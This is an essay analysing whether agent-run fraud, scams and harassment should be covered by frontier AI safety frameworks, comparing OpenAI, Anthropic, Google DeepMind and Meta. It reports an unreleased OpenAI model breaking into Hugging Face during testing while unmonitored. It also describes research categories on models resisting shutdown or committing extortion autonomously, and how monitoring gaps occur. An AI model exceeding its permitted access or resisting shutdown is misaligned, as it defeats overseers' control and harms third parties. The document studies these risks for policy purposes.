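# Whether agent-run fraud, scams and harassment belong in frontier AI misuse threat models

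## What frontier threat models are and which harms they cover

A frontier safety framework is a published set of rules that states which severe dangers an AI developer tests its most capable models for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all have one. These frameworks mostly cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the loss of human control over AI systems. The companies mostly handle fraud, scams and harassment under other rules. That division took shape when AI models mainly produced text for a person to use. Models can now work through tools for long stretches on their own, and one criminal could set many of them on many victims at once, which raises the question of whether frontier frameworks should cover such crimes too.

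METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, proposed the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. Sixteen companies promised to publish their own at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published policies by December 2025. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one. OpenAI has added a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet that law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Legislators therefore have some say, alongside the companies, in which dangers the frameworks cover.

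### From a threat model to a release decision

Each framework rests on a set of threat models. A threat model describes a path from an actor, through a capability of the AI system, to a specific harm. "AI could help terrorists" does not qualify, because nobody could test it. The writer has to specify which terrorists, what they cannot do today, and what the AI system would do for them. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause the harm. Developers treat harm that a system causes on its own initiative separately, usually as loss of control or misalignment (a system pursuing aims its developers did not intend).

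Biological weapons are the standard case, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets it out clearly. The actor is a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The capability is help creating a known biological or chemical threat. The harm is that attacks by terrorists and other non-state groups become more likely and more frequent.

The testers then have to measure uplift, which is how much more an actor, such as the novice, can do with the model than with the tools already available. OpenAI compares the model with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, so a model that only repeats what a search engine would have found that year provides no uplift. METR describes two ways to test for uplift. Testers can ask the model questions designed with biologists and compare its answers with those of experts. They can also run uplift trials, which measure how much access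 to the model helps novices with the work.

If the model gives a novice meaningful help, it has reached the level OpenAI calls High. OpenAI may not release it until safeguards against misuse are in place. A rule of this kind is a release gate. OpenAI must also protect the model's weights (the parameters that make it work) from theft. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards are enough, company leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The next level, Critical, is for a model that could, for instance, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

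Test results do not always show whether a model has crossed a threshold, and OpenAI has said that it may then assume that it has. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after internal tests on Astra, which was unreleased at the time, OpenAI could not rule out Critical capabilities in cybersecurity.

The other three companies connect the same parts differently. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), testers use "alert thresholds" meant to flag a model before it reaches the dangerous level. A governance body then judges the risk that remains after safeguards, and may consider whether another company's public model already has the same capability with weaker protection. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company first names the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, then works back to the scenarios that could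 produce them and the capabilities each scenario would need. Its testers examine the model without safeguards to get an upper bound on the risk, and one of two named executives decides on release.

Anthropic has loosened the link between capability thresholds and release decisions. Its first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that Anthropic cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic also publishes risk reports that assess whether the benefits of its models justify their dangers.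 Companies therefore take on different obligations when they include a harm in their frameworks.

### What the current frameworks cover

| Developer and version | Misuse | Other dangers | Fraud, scams and harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, both known and novel | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development | No threshold |
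| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks | AI that speeds up its own improvement | No tracked category |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Loss of control | No category |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Automated AI research; misalignment | No risk domain |
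| Meta, version 2, undated | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks | Loss of control | Large-scale fraud, extortion and scams, as a cybersecurity outcome; harassment absent |

OpenAI appears twice because its two documents serve different purposes. The company wrote the newer one to comply with the law, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for how it handles the most serious risks, according to OpenAI (2026).

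Meta is the only one of the four to list fraud, and none of them lists harassment. Outside these four, policies commonly cover only catastrophic harms, but some go further. Among the twelve policies METR compared, Cohere's also covers malware and child sexual exploitation, and NVIDIA's also covers unlawful discrimination at scale. METR's list of the threat models covered by the twelve has no separate entry for fraud or harassment.

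The frameworks do cover deceiving people, though usually as a step towards something else. Meta lists mass-producing tailored phishing messages as one of the capabilities that would help an intruder break into a company's network. OpenAI has a research category for models that can carry out long sequences of actions without human direction, and mentions that such a model might have to trick people along the way.

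The harm closest to fraud in these threat models is harmful manipulation. OpenAI describes this as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, and its examples are influence operations, election interference and campaigns to sway public opinion. Under Google DeepMind's broader wording, a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and severe harm could reasonably result. Scams change their victims' beliefs and behaviour, so a large enough scam operation could arguably qualify, but Google DeepMind does not mention scams. It calls its threshold exploratory, and OpenAI calls its own approach exploratory too.

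OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes autonomous conduct by a model that would amount to extortion or theft if a human did it. Extortion on the model's own initiative would therefore count as loss of control, but extortion at a customer's request would be misuse, and the misuse categories do not mention extortion.

A company may prohibit a harm, or consider it important, even if its framework leaves that harm out. Anthropic's framework has no threshold for cyberattacks, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Amodei, who runs the company, uses a cyberattack and a biological weapon as its two examples of misuse. Anthropic's Usage Policy, which binds its customers, covers fraud and fake accounts. The *2026 Usage Policy update* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company moved restrictions from separate sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation into a single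 section on deceptive campaigns, whether political or commercial. Anthropic had found state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms using its Claude models to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites.

Usage policies and frontier frameworks serve different purposes, however. A usage policy prohibits conduct, and the company enforces it largely through post-deployment monitoring, which means watching how people use a model after its release. A frontier framework requires the company to look for a dangerous capability before release, whether or not anyone has yet abused it. Much of the disagreement over fraud is about which of the two suits it better.

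### Three harms and the part an agent could play

Romance and investment scams depend on patience. Suppose a stranger writes to a retired teacher, apparently by mistake, and they start talking every day. After six weeks, the stranger mentions a trading site. The teacher puts in a small sum, watches it grow on the screen, and is able to withdraw some of it. The teacher then deposits their savings, and the site turns out to be fake.

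An impersonation scam can be over in an hour, because the victim already trusts the person being impersonated. For example, an employee in accounts might get a video call from someone with the finance director's face and voice, who asks for an urgent payment to a new supplier before the banks close.

Harassment need not involve money. For example, someone with a grudge against a local journalist might spend weeks sending her hundreds of messages from accounts that look unrelated, posting false accusations under her articles, and writing to her employer. Banks would have no loss to record, and a moderator who saw only one of the messages might think it trivial.

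People committed all of these long before AI, and AI can enter them in two different ways. In the first, the AI drafts text and the criminal still runs the operation. The criminal behind the romance scam, for example, asks a chatbot for a warm opening message in good Portuguese, pastes it into a messaging app, and does everything else by hand, including finding the teacher, remembering the grandson's name, answering at midnight, and keeping the story straight across several other victims.

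In the second, the criminal hands the operation over to an AI agent, a model connected to tools and memory that carries out many steps towards a goal with little human direction. The agent might search for likely victims, open the accounts, keep up the conversations for weeks, retrieve what each victim said a month ago, and alert the operator only when someone is ready to pay. Agent-run fraud is fraud in which AI agents carry out most such steps, instead of only drafting text. Agents could also run the other two crimes. An agent could research a company's payment routines and place the call, or create the seemingly unrelated accounts that pursue the journalist and keep them all posting.

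Real operations will often fall between the two, with software handling the messages, for example, and a person taking over for the phone call. The distinction still matters for threat models because it changes what testers would have to measure. To test a drafting tool, they can read what it writes and check whether it refuses. To test an agent, they would have to watch it carry out a long task in which it manages accounts and tries to persuade real or simulated people. The distinction also matters for the scale of the crime, because a criminal who does the work by hand can keep up only a limited number of conversations, however good the drafts are. Agents could remove that limit, although others, such as the difficulty of moving stolen money, might remain.

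### The question and three answers to it

Developers have to decide whether to include agent-run fraud, impersonation and harassment among the dangers they write threat models for and test for before release. One view is that frontier threat models should cover only catastrophic events, which OpenAI identifies with five criteria, and leave the rest to usage policies, monitoring and the police. A second is that developers should list these harms as catastrophic outcomes once they reach a certain scale, as Meta already does with fraud. A third is that developers should assess them before release but in their own category, with tests and responses designed for harm made up of many separate injuries. The fraud work of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, offers a starting point for this approach.

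## The case for limiting frontier threat models to catastrophic events

Someone may consider fraud a serious crime and still want to keep it out of frontier threat models because they regard a release gate as the wrong tool against it. A release gate can delay a model for every user because of tests that the developer ran before anyone had abused it. On this view, such a delay is justified only for harms that nobody could contain or repair afterwards. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains an explicit rule of this kind.

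### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI sets capability thresholds and a release gate only for what it calls Tracked Categories. A capability belongs in one if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. The risk has to meet all five criteria. OpenAI defines them briefly and says little about why it chose them, but their purposes are fairly easy to infer.

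OpenAI considers a risk plausible if it can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI would enable severe harm. This excludes dangers that people can imagine but cannot explain step by step. Fraud does well on at least the pathway requirement, because investigators already know every step of a romance scam, from the first message to the fake trading site.

A risk is measurable if OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. Without such tests, nobody could tell when a model had crossed a threshold. For biological weapons, the company tests whether a model can supply critical information at five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Testers could divide a scam into stages too, such as finding victims, winning their trust and getting paid. It is less clear how well the scores would track total losses, which also depend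 on banks, messaging platforms and the victims themselves. But biological tests have a similar gap, since an attack requires much more than a model's good answers about laboratory work. Measurability is therefore a weak reason for treating scams and biological weapons differently.

OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It says it set this threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. No single scam comes near the threshold. If each victim lost $5,000, a criminal would need 20 million victims to cause even $100 billion of damage. Fraud can therefore qualify only if OpenAI adds up a very large number of separate losses.

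In its framework, OpenAI accepts that many crimes can together amount to a severe harm, at least when an unusually autonomous model commits them. One of its Research Categories, which are areas it studies but does not yet track, is Autonomous Replication and Adaptation. This category covers a model that can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and commit illegal activities that "collectively" cause severe harm, whether on instruction or on its own initiative.

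A risk is net new if existing tools, such as those available in 2021, could not produce the outcome without frontier AI. This test is probably meant to identify harms that a developer's decision can affect, since withholding a model would protect nobody if criminals could do the same damage without it. Criminals were running romance scams, impersonating executives and harassing journalists well before 2021, so on the plainest reading agent-run fraud is not net new.

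OpenAI's full wording makes that reading harder to defend. It also counts an outcome as new if it was previously impossible "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". One person holding ten thousand patient conversations at once might be new in all three respects. Computer intrusion is an old crime too, but OpenAI tracks cyberattacks, and one danger it names is that models could automate existing attacks and increase their volume. So anyone who uses this criterion to exclude fraud has to show more than that fraud is old. They have to show that agents would not greatly change who can commit it, how much they can commit, or what it costs them.

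The last criterion, that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable, most weakens the case for including fraud. A harm qualifies if people feel it at once or if no feasible measure could remedy it. In the romance scam, the teacher pays nothing for the first six weeks, and the largest payment comes later still. During that time the bank can question a transfer, the messaging platform can close the account, and the AI developer can notice the same script in hundreds of other conversations. Banks and police sometimes recover part of the money.

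An impersonation scam can be over in an hour, and many victims never get their savings back. For those victims the harm is both quick and permanent. But the criterion applies to the severe harm, and one victim's loss is not severe in OpenAI's sense. The combined losses from many scams may be severe, but they build up over months, and shutting down the operation stops them from growing. Fraud therefore fails one of OpenAI's criteria whether it counts losses individually or together. This is the framework's best argument for exclusion, and it depends on someone being able to shut the operation down.

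OpenAI credits Meta's earlier framework with helping to inform the criteria, although Meta itself lists large-scale fraud.

The criteria date from April 2025, and OpenAI has since promised to revise the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the plan in August 2026, after a security incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the platform during testing. OpenAI described changes to monitoring, alignment and security during training and deployment, but proposed no new criteria for choosing which harms to track.

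OpenAI was still applying the framework in September, when *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety* news page shows no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026, so the five criteria appear to remain in force.

### The removal of persuasion

The first version of the framework, from late 2023, had a persuasion category that came closer to fraud, alongside categories for cybersecurity, weapons, model autonomy and "unknown unknowns". In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the old definition of Critical persuasion. A model would reach that level if its content could get almost anyone to act "on a belief that goes against their natural interest". That fairly describes a retired teacher putting savings into a fake trading site, although the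 public argument about the category was mostly about elections and propaganda.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and did not keep it as a Research Category. It said that persuasion risks did not fit the framework's criteria, including its specific definition of severe harm, and that many of them needed solutions at the level of society. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (its published rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations.

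For the society-wide part, OpenAI pointed to its work on content provenance, or records of where media came from. It sits on the steering committee of C2PA, a provenance standards body, and had supported provenance bills in Florida and California. Provenance records might help an employee check a video of the finance director, but they would do little to stop a scam carried out through a long exchange of text messages. The limits on campaigning have no bearing on fraud. Of the measures OpenAI named, the misuse investigations are the most likely to catch a scammer.

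In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions to the change for *Fortune*. Oren Etzioni, founder of an organisation that offers tools against AI-manipulated content, thought it was a mistake to downgrade deception while language models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought it would be a troubling trend if companies gave risks lower priority just as their systems were "inching up" on them. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe was more neutral and said OpenAI had moved from treating persuasion as a core risk to treating it as a matter for regulation or for its existing usage rules.

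Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several policy institutes, made the criticism most relevant to fraud. She argued that OpenAI had ignored context, because persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to particular individuals, such as children or people who know little about AI. Scammers look for people who are easy to deceive, so an average effect across all users could hide a large effect on the likely victims. Her point challenges the idea that a developer should care only about harms that reach OpenAI's bar for severity, although it does not show that this harm reaches it.

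One AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, whom Goldman and Kahn did not name, defended the decision. He thought OpenAI could reasonably handle malicious persuasion through its terms of service, that the risk would be hard to evaluate before release, and that it was more amorphous than a weapons attack or a cyberattack. The last point is weaker for fraud than for propaganda, because people disagree about when political persuasion becomes manipulation, while a fake trading site is clearly fraud.

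*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary that makes several criticisms of the new version, also says the removal was right. It expresses little concern about models changing people's views, which had been OpenAI's focus, but some concern about their capacity for manipulation and deception. OpenAI could have had good reasons to stop testing whether a model can shift political opinions, but those reasons would not automatically apply to a model that can deceive one person for six weeks.

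Mowshowitz wanted persuasion back in the framework, and his argument addresses the requirement that harms be instantaneous or irremediable. He agrees that if people can deal with a harm after it starts and muddle through, that is a good reason to leave it out. But he argues that persuasion might not stay correctable, because the people who would normally notice the problem and stop it might themselves have been talked out of doing so. He adds that a preparedness framework is meant to track risks long before they become problems.

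Mowshowitz's objection is a good argument about extreme persuasion, but it applies only partly to fraud. Scam victims sometimes defend the scammer to their own families, and a bank clerk's warning may make no difference. But the bank, the police and the AI developer are usually outside the conversation, so they can block a payment or close an account without first changing the victim's mind. The objection would apply fully only if agents deceived these institutions as well as the victims. A capable agent might do this, for example by answering a bank's security questions, but that is a more specific claim than his general one about persuasion.

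OpenAI brought back a form of the category in May 2026, when it included harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework. Its view of how to address the risk had changed little. It maintains that measures such as post-deployment monitoring are often a better response to manipulation than tests before release. OpenAI also estimates the severity and probability of harm for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not yet for manipulation.

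### Why a correctable harm may not need a release gate

OpenAI's preference for monitoring rests on the general argument that a developer can only guess how criminals will use a model until it is released. After release, the developer can see what they try, close their accounts, train the model to refuse similar requests, and warn banks about the method. If the early damage is small and the developer can limit further damage, it loses little by waiting for this information. A release gate, meanwhile, burdens everyone, including people who would have used the same model to detect scams.

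*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* takes the argument further than most defenders of the narrow scope would, suggesting that even biological, chemical and cyber misuse is relatively low-stakes for a model that the developer runs on its own servers. Its reasoning is that small-scale misuse will probably come first, people will notice it, and the developer can withdraw the model. Those who find this too relaxed about biological weapons need a reason why the first misuse would be small for fraud but might not be for a pathogen. The usual reason is that a released pathogen spreads by itself, whereas a scammer has to deceive each new victim.

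The argument also depends on the developer keeping control of the model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the developer cannot withdraw it or monitor conversations after release. The developer's last chance to act is therefore the decision to release, although banks and platforms could still respond to fraud afterwards. Someone who holds this view might consistently accept making release conditional on fraud risk for open-weight models, but not for models offered only through a company's own service.

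Speed also matters. Suppose a scam operation takes $5,000 from each of 20 new victims a day, and investigators close it after 30 days. By then it has harmed 600 people and taken $3 million. If agents let the same operator reach 20,000 victims a day and investigators still need 30 days, the operation harms 600,000 people and takes $3 billion. Investigators would have to stop it in about 43 minutes to hold the number of victims to 600. Even $3 billion is far below OpenAI's bar for severe harm, but calling the harm "correctable" means something different when it grows a thousand times faster and investigators still take as long to stop it.

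OpenAI tests its models for fraud before release, even though its framework leaves fraud out. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), when Astra acts as an agent it handles harmful requests, including requests to commit fraud, more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's agent tests draw on difficult examples from real use and score the model's actions as well as its final answer. Supporters of a narrow framework can fairly cite this as evidence that ordinary safety testing already includes agents.

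Such tests, though, measure whether the model behaves safely when someone makes a harmful request. A frontier evaluation would measure how much fraud the model could carry out if a criminal got past its refusals. OpenAI tests biological and cyber capabilities in this way, using versions of its models that almost never refuse. And since fraud is not a Tracked Category, no result on a fraud test would trigger the framework's release gate.

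### How others draw the boundary

The companies have also defended a narrow scope together. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives the reasoning of an industry body whose members then were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It describes frontier frameworks as an extra layer of scrutiny for risks that conventional risk management may not handle adequately, and it names four features that make a risk suitable for one:

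- The model adds risk beyond what existing tools, such as search engines, already create.
- The harm could be severe and large in scale.
- A credible pathway leads to extreme harm, even if that outcome is unlikely.
- The impact could be instantaneous or irreversible.

These criteria are close to OpenAI's but don't require the risk to be measurable. The Forum is more explicit that speed matters because the risks that belong in a framework typically give so little warning before they fully appear that developers may not have time to react. Fraud gives plenty of warning through complaints, bank reports and closed accounts. By the Forum's reasoning, this is a substantial reason to handle it through ordinary risk management.

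The Forum gives tens of billions of dollars as an example of large-scale economic damage, and notes that the United Kingdom's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic at tens of billions of pounds or more than 1,000 deaths. OpenAI's earlier framework sets a higher bar of hundreds of billions of dollars. Its newer framework sets a far lower one, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but requires the harm to come from a single incident. It is unclear whether the thousands of payments in a scam campaign would count as one incident. The case for excluding scams on size alone therefore depends on which document is used.

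Another of the Forum's reasons is that governments across jurisdictions generally acknowledge the risks in frontier frameworks, whereas culture may shape how people see other AI risks. That is a reasonable worry about political persuasion, and perhaps about some kinds of harassment, but it applies poorly to fraud because theft by deception is a crime almost everywhere.

The Forum reports an emerging consensus on weapons, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour, but it expects that other domains may join this list and recommends using the four features to assess new candidates. Any addition would burden its members, which is a reason to examine their reasoning closely but does not make it wrong.

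Anthropic limits its frontier policy by the scale of the danger. In announcing version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) calls it a voluntary framework for mitigating catastrophic risks. The current version, 3.4, keeps that focus and leaves fraud to the Usage Policy. The Responsible Scaling Policy also requires extensive procedures for risk reports and their external review, including rules on how Anthropic selects reviewers and what access they get. Applying these procedures to every harmful use of a model would be expensive.

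The idea of reserving advance commitments for a short list of capabilities is older than OpenAI's five criteria. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed six possible future capabilities that could deserve advance preparation and commitments to avoid catastrophic risks. A tripwire is a capability whose appearance triggers a response agreed beforehand. The paper came out in December 2024, when few frameworks had been through a second version, and is now mainly of historical interest, but its logic still holds. Agreeing on a response beforehand is most valuable when there will be no time to work one out later.

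### The argument from scarce attention

These points support a broader argument for focusing on the risks where mistakes are hardest to learn from. The people who write threat models, run demanding tests and decide on releases have limited time, and a company will tolerate only so many delays. If a model helps someone start a pandemic, the first case may kill millions of people before the developer can learn from it. A new kind of scam also hurts its first victims, but banks, police and developers can learn from the first wave what to look for before the second. An hour of work before release is therefore worth more when it goes toward preventing a pandemic, even if scams are far more likely.

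OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how demanding safeguards against frontier threats can be. To bring its safeguards up to what Astra required, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It put its largest planned run on hold and left many other research workloads paused while it moved them to more secure systems. It also estimated that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computing power used to run models) being monitored. A single category at the Critical level was a large part of the reason for these measures. A company that had to respond in the same way to a dozen lesser harms would either stop releasing models or, more probably, stop taking its thresholds seriously.

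The same episode also shows a danger in concentrating attention. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and did not monitor every training run and internal use in which models had tools. Constantin reports that the model that broke into Hugging Face was not monitored at all because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's abilities. A developer that treats fraud as a low priority may likewise monitor it poorly, but the case for leaving fraud to monitoring assumes that the monitoring is good.

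It is also unclear how much work on the different dangers draws on the same people and time. A specialist in payment fraud would not otherwise be designing virology tests, and OpenAI already pays people to test and investigate fraud. The scarcer resources are probably the Safety Advisory Group's time, the days available for testing before a release, and management's willingness to delay a product. If a fraud assessment used little of these, the argument from scarce attention would count against a release gate for fraud but hardly against writing a threat model for it.

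The rest of the argument depends on four factual claims about fraud and harassment. The combined losses must stay below the catastrophic bar, or approach it slowly enough for people to react. Agents must not give criminals so much more reach that an old crime becomes a new one in practice. Developers, banks or platforms must be able to detect mass abuse and stop it while the total is still small, even when the criminal uses an open-weight model. And the harm must be repairable, which is much more plausible for lost money, which a bank can sometimes return, than for a journalist who gives up her work after weeks of abuse.

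## The case for listing large-scale fraud as a catastrophic outcome

Meta's criteria for what to include in its framework are almost the same as OpenAI's, yet Meta lists large-scale fraud as a catastrophic outcome, alongside chemical weapons and attacks on corporate networks. This may be partly because Meta starts from outcomes, which it expects to change less than the models do. Under that approach, a loss of many billions of dollars should matter about as much whether it comes from one attack on a payment system or from a million emptied savings accounts.

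Meta does not explicitly make this argument for listing fraud, and its framework does not explain how fraud meets the criteria. Most of the case therefore has to come from the framework's wording and the tests Meta has run under it.

### How the outcome changed between versions

Meta's framework included fraud from the beginning. In version 1.1, Meta (2025) named three catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity. One of them, Cyber 3, was widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations through "scaled long form fraud and scams". Meta does not define "long form", but it presumably means scams that need a long conversation, such as the one that cost the retired teacher their savings. Meta rewrote the outcome for version 2 in April 2026.

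| | Version 1.1, February 2025 | Version 2, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Widespread economic damage | Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss |
| Crimes | Fraud and scams | Fraud, extortion and scams |
| What AI automates | The whole scam, from end to end | Any of several steps, or a combination |
| Cost comparison | Much cheaper than black-market services | Much cheaper or faster than is feasible without frontier AI |
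| Example capabilities | Using websites and tools in long tasks with many steps | Moving funds; managing accounts |
| Response to high risk | Do not release | Release only with adequate safeguards |
| Response to critical risk | Stop development | Continue development only with adequate safeguards |

Adding extortion brings the outcome closer to harassment, since an extortionist may send threats for weeks. But the outcome requires casualties or financial loss, so abuse that drives journalists out of their work without taking their money would not count. The mention of casualties probably comes from a shared template, since Meta uses the same phrase in all three cybersecurity outcomes and gives no example of a scam that would cause casualties.

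The most important change is in what AI has to automate. A model that handled every conversation but left people to handle the money would not have met the conditions of the earlier scenario. It might meet those of the later one, because automating a single step can be enough if it makes the scam much larger and much cheaper or faster.

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the new version as "more rigorous". That is fair for the description of fraud, which is now far more specific. The responses to high and critical risk sound softer, but the practical difference at the high level is modest, because under version 1.1 Meta would also have added safeguards to bring a high-risk model down to moderate risk and could then have released it.

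### Moving money and managing accounts

Threat scenario TS.3.1 describes how a model could lead to this outcome, with criminals running familiar scams on a much larger scale. Meta's examples are phishing, impersonation, baiting (luring victims with something attractive, such as a free download) and pig butchering, a common name for romance and investment scams like the teacher's. AI would do some or all of the work of choosing victims, writing messages, inventing personalities, building trust, avoiding detection, coordinating across platforms and moving the money.

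Meta names two capabilities that could make this possible. The first is automated financial operations, in which an AI system runs long chains of bank accounts, payment accounts and cryptocurrency wallets, and adapts when anti-money-laundering controls block it. Scam centres could then launder money faster than their staff can today. The second is automated account management, in which an AI system creates and runs tens of thousands of realistic social media and financial accounts and gets them past platforms' identity checks. Scammers could then approach victims worldwide at the same time, and Meta expects a larger share of them to pay.

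Neither capability depends much on persuasive writing. Suppose a scam centre persuades 100 people a day to pay $5,000 each, but can launder only $200,000 of that $500,000 before banks freeze the rest. Laundering capacity limits the operation's growth. A more persuasive chatbot would not increase the centre's income, while an agent that could launder the whole sum would multiply it by two and a half.

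The two capabilities also weaken the argument that fraud is correctable. A bank has a fair chance of recovering a payment that is still in the first account it reached, but a much smaller one if an agent has split it among forty wallets within minutes. A platform that closes 500 fake accounts does not stop the operation if an agent replaces them the same day. So the best argument for Meta's entry is probably that automation could remove the remedies that make ordinary fraud manageable.

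### How scams pass nearly the same criteria

Meta includes a risk only if it is plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Meta has no separate counterpart to OpenAI's fifth criterion, that a risk be measurable, but it counts a risk as plausible only if it can define at least one scenario that testers could simulate. Scams easily meet this requirement because testers can stage a conversation with a simulated victim, and they could give an agent mock bank accounts to move money through.

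Much of Meta's disagreement with OpenAI comes from how each defines catastrophe. Meta requires effects that are large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible, but it sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars. Suppose an operator runs 30,000 accounts, each holding ten conversations, and starts again with new targets every two months. If 1% of the targets pay $5,000, the operator takes $90 million a year. OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars is more than a thousand times higher, but the losses could well count as "significant financial loss". Because Meta gives no figure, nobody outside the company can tell whether its framework would treat such an operation as a catastrophe or an ordinary crime.

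Meta defines "net new" much as OpenAI does, but version 2 of its framework changed the baseline. Meta originally compared the outcome with what existing tools and resources allowed, which by 2025 included chatbots and downloadable models. It now compares the outcome with what existing tools allow "without access to general-purpose AI". If criminals already run scams with a downloaded model, the older wording could suggest that the outcome is no longer new and so no longer belongs in the framework. The newer wording prevents the spread of AI-run scams from being a reason to exclude them.

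Lower cost is the strongest reason to consider agent-run scams new. In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) estimated from a simulated online environment that a romance scam costs over 90% less with moderately sized open models than with human labour.

The last criterion is again the hardest for fraud to meet. The argument about vanishing remedies is the better one for including fraud, but it covers only operations that move money and replace accounts faster than banks and platforms can respond, and most scams today probably don't. Someone could also argue that fraud always qualifies, because Meta applies the criterion to an outcome "once realized", and victims have already felt the losses by the time they are large enough to count as catastrophic. That reading is too broad, because almost any harm would pass, including damage that builds up over decades.

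The main objection comes from Meta, which writes immediately after the criteria that some catastrophic harms may not meet all four because, for example, they "unfold gradually" or people can partly remedy them. Meta handles such harms through safety and integrity processes outside the framework. Thousands of separate scams fit that description well. This caveat does not appear in version 1.1, so Meta added it in the same revision that widened Cyber 3.

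The two passages are compatible if Meta leaves ordinary scams to its integrity teams and reserves Cyber 3 for an extreme case in which the usual remedies fail. This division is sensible, and the two example capabilities fit it well. But the outcome mentions only casualties or significant financial loss, not speed or recovery. Someone who applied Meta's criteria strictly to that wording could leave fraud out, as OpenAI does.

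Meta also has more reason than most developers to think about scams, because so many reach people through its platforms. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* recounts a Reuters report that Meta projected about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or roughly $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. The figure measures Meta's revenue, not victims' losses, but it suggests that Meta's staff see a great deal of fraud, which should help them write a realistic threat model. The framework is still narrow, since a rule on releasing AI models would do nothing about those advertisements.

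### The search for bottlenecks

Meta sets a numerical threshold for its first two cybersecurity outcomes, breaking into networks and exploiting unknown software flaws. It gives the model simple hacking exercises and allows ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the exercises in every category, Meta rates it as moderate risk or lower. If the model solves 75% or more in any category, Meta provisionally rates it as high risk and will not deploy it before running harder, more realistic tests.

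Cyber 3 has no such number. Meta studies how scams currently work, looks for the largest bottlenecks that AI could remove, and promises to build a test and set a threshold for each relevant capability. This is a reasonable start, because a general score for "fraud ability" would combine skills of very different value to a criminal. But until Meta publishes the thresholds, no test result obliges it to declare a high risk of fraud.

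Meta first reported on this process in April 2026, for Muse Spark, the model behind its Meta AI assistant. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the company Charlemagne Labs wrote a detailed threat model and analysed the economics of the main kinds of scam, including pig butchering and spear phishing (phishing tailored to a particular person). The analysis covered what each operation needs and what each step costs.

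Charlemagne Labs identified several bottlenecks that highly capable AI might reduce or remove. Those it might ease most were outside social engineering (manipulating people into doing something that harms them). Meta gives automated hacking and automated reconnaissance (gathering information on targets) as examples. This matters because public discussion of AI scams tends to focus on how convincing the messages are. If Charlemagne Labs is right, a developer that tests only for persuasive conversation will miss much of what could let scams grow.

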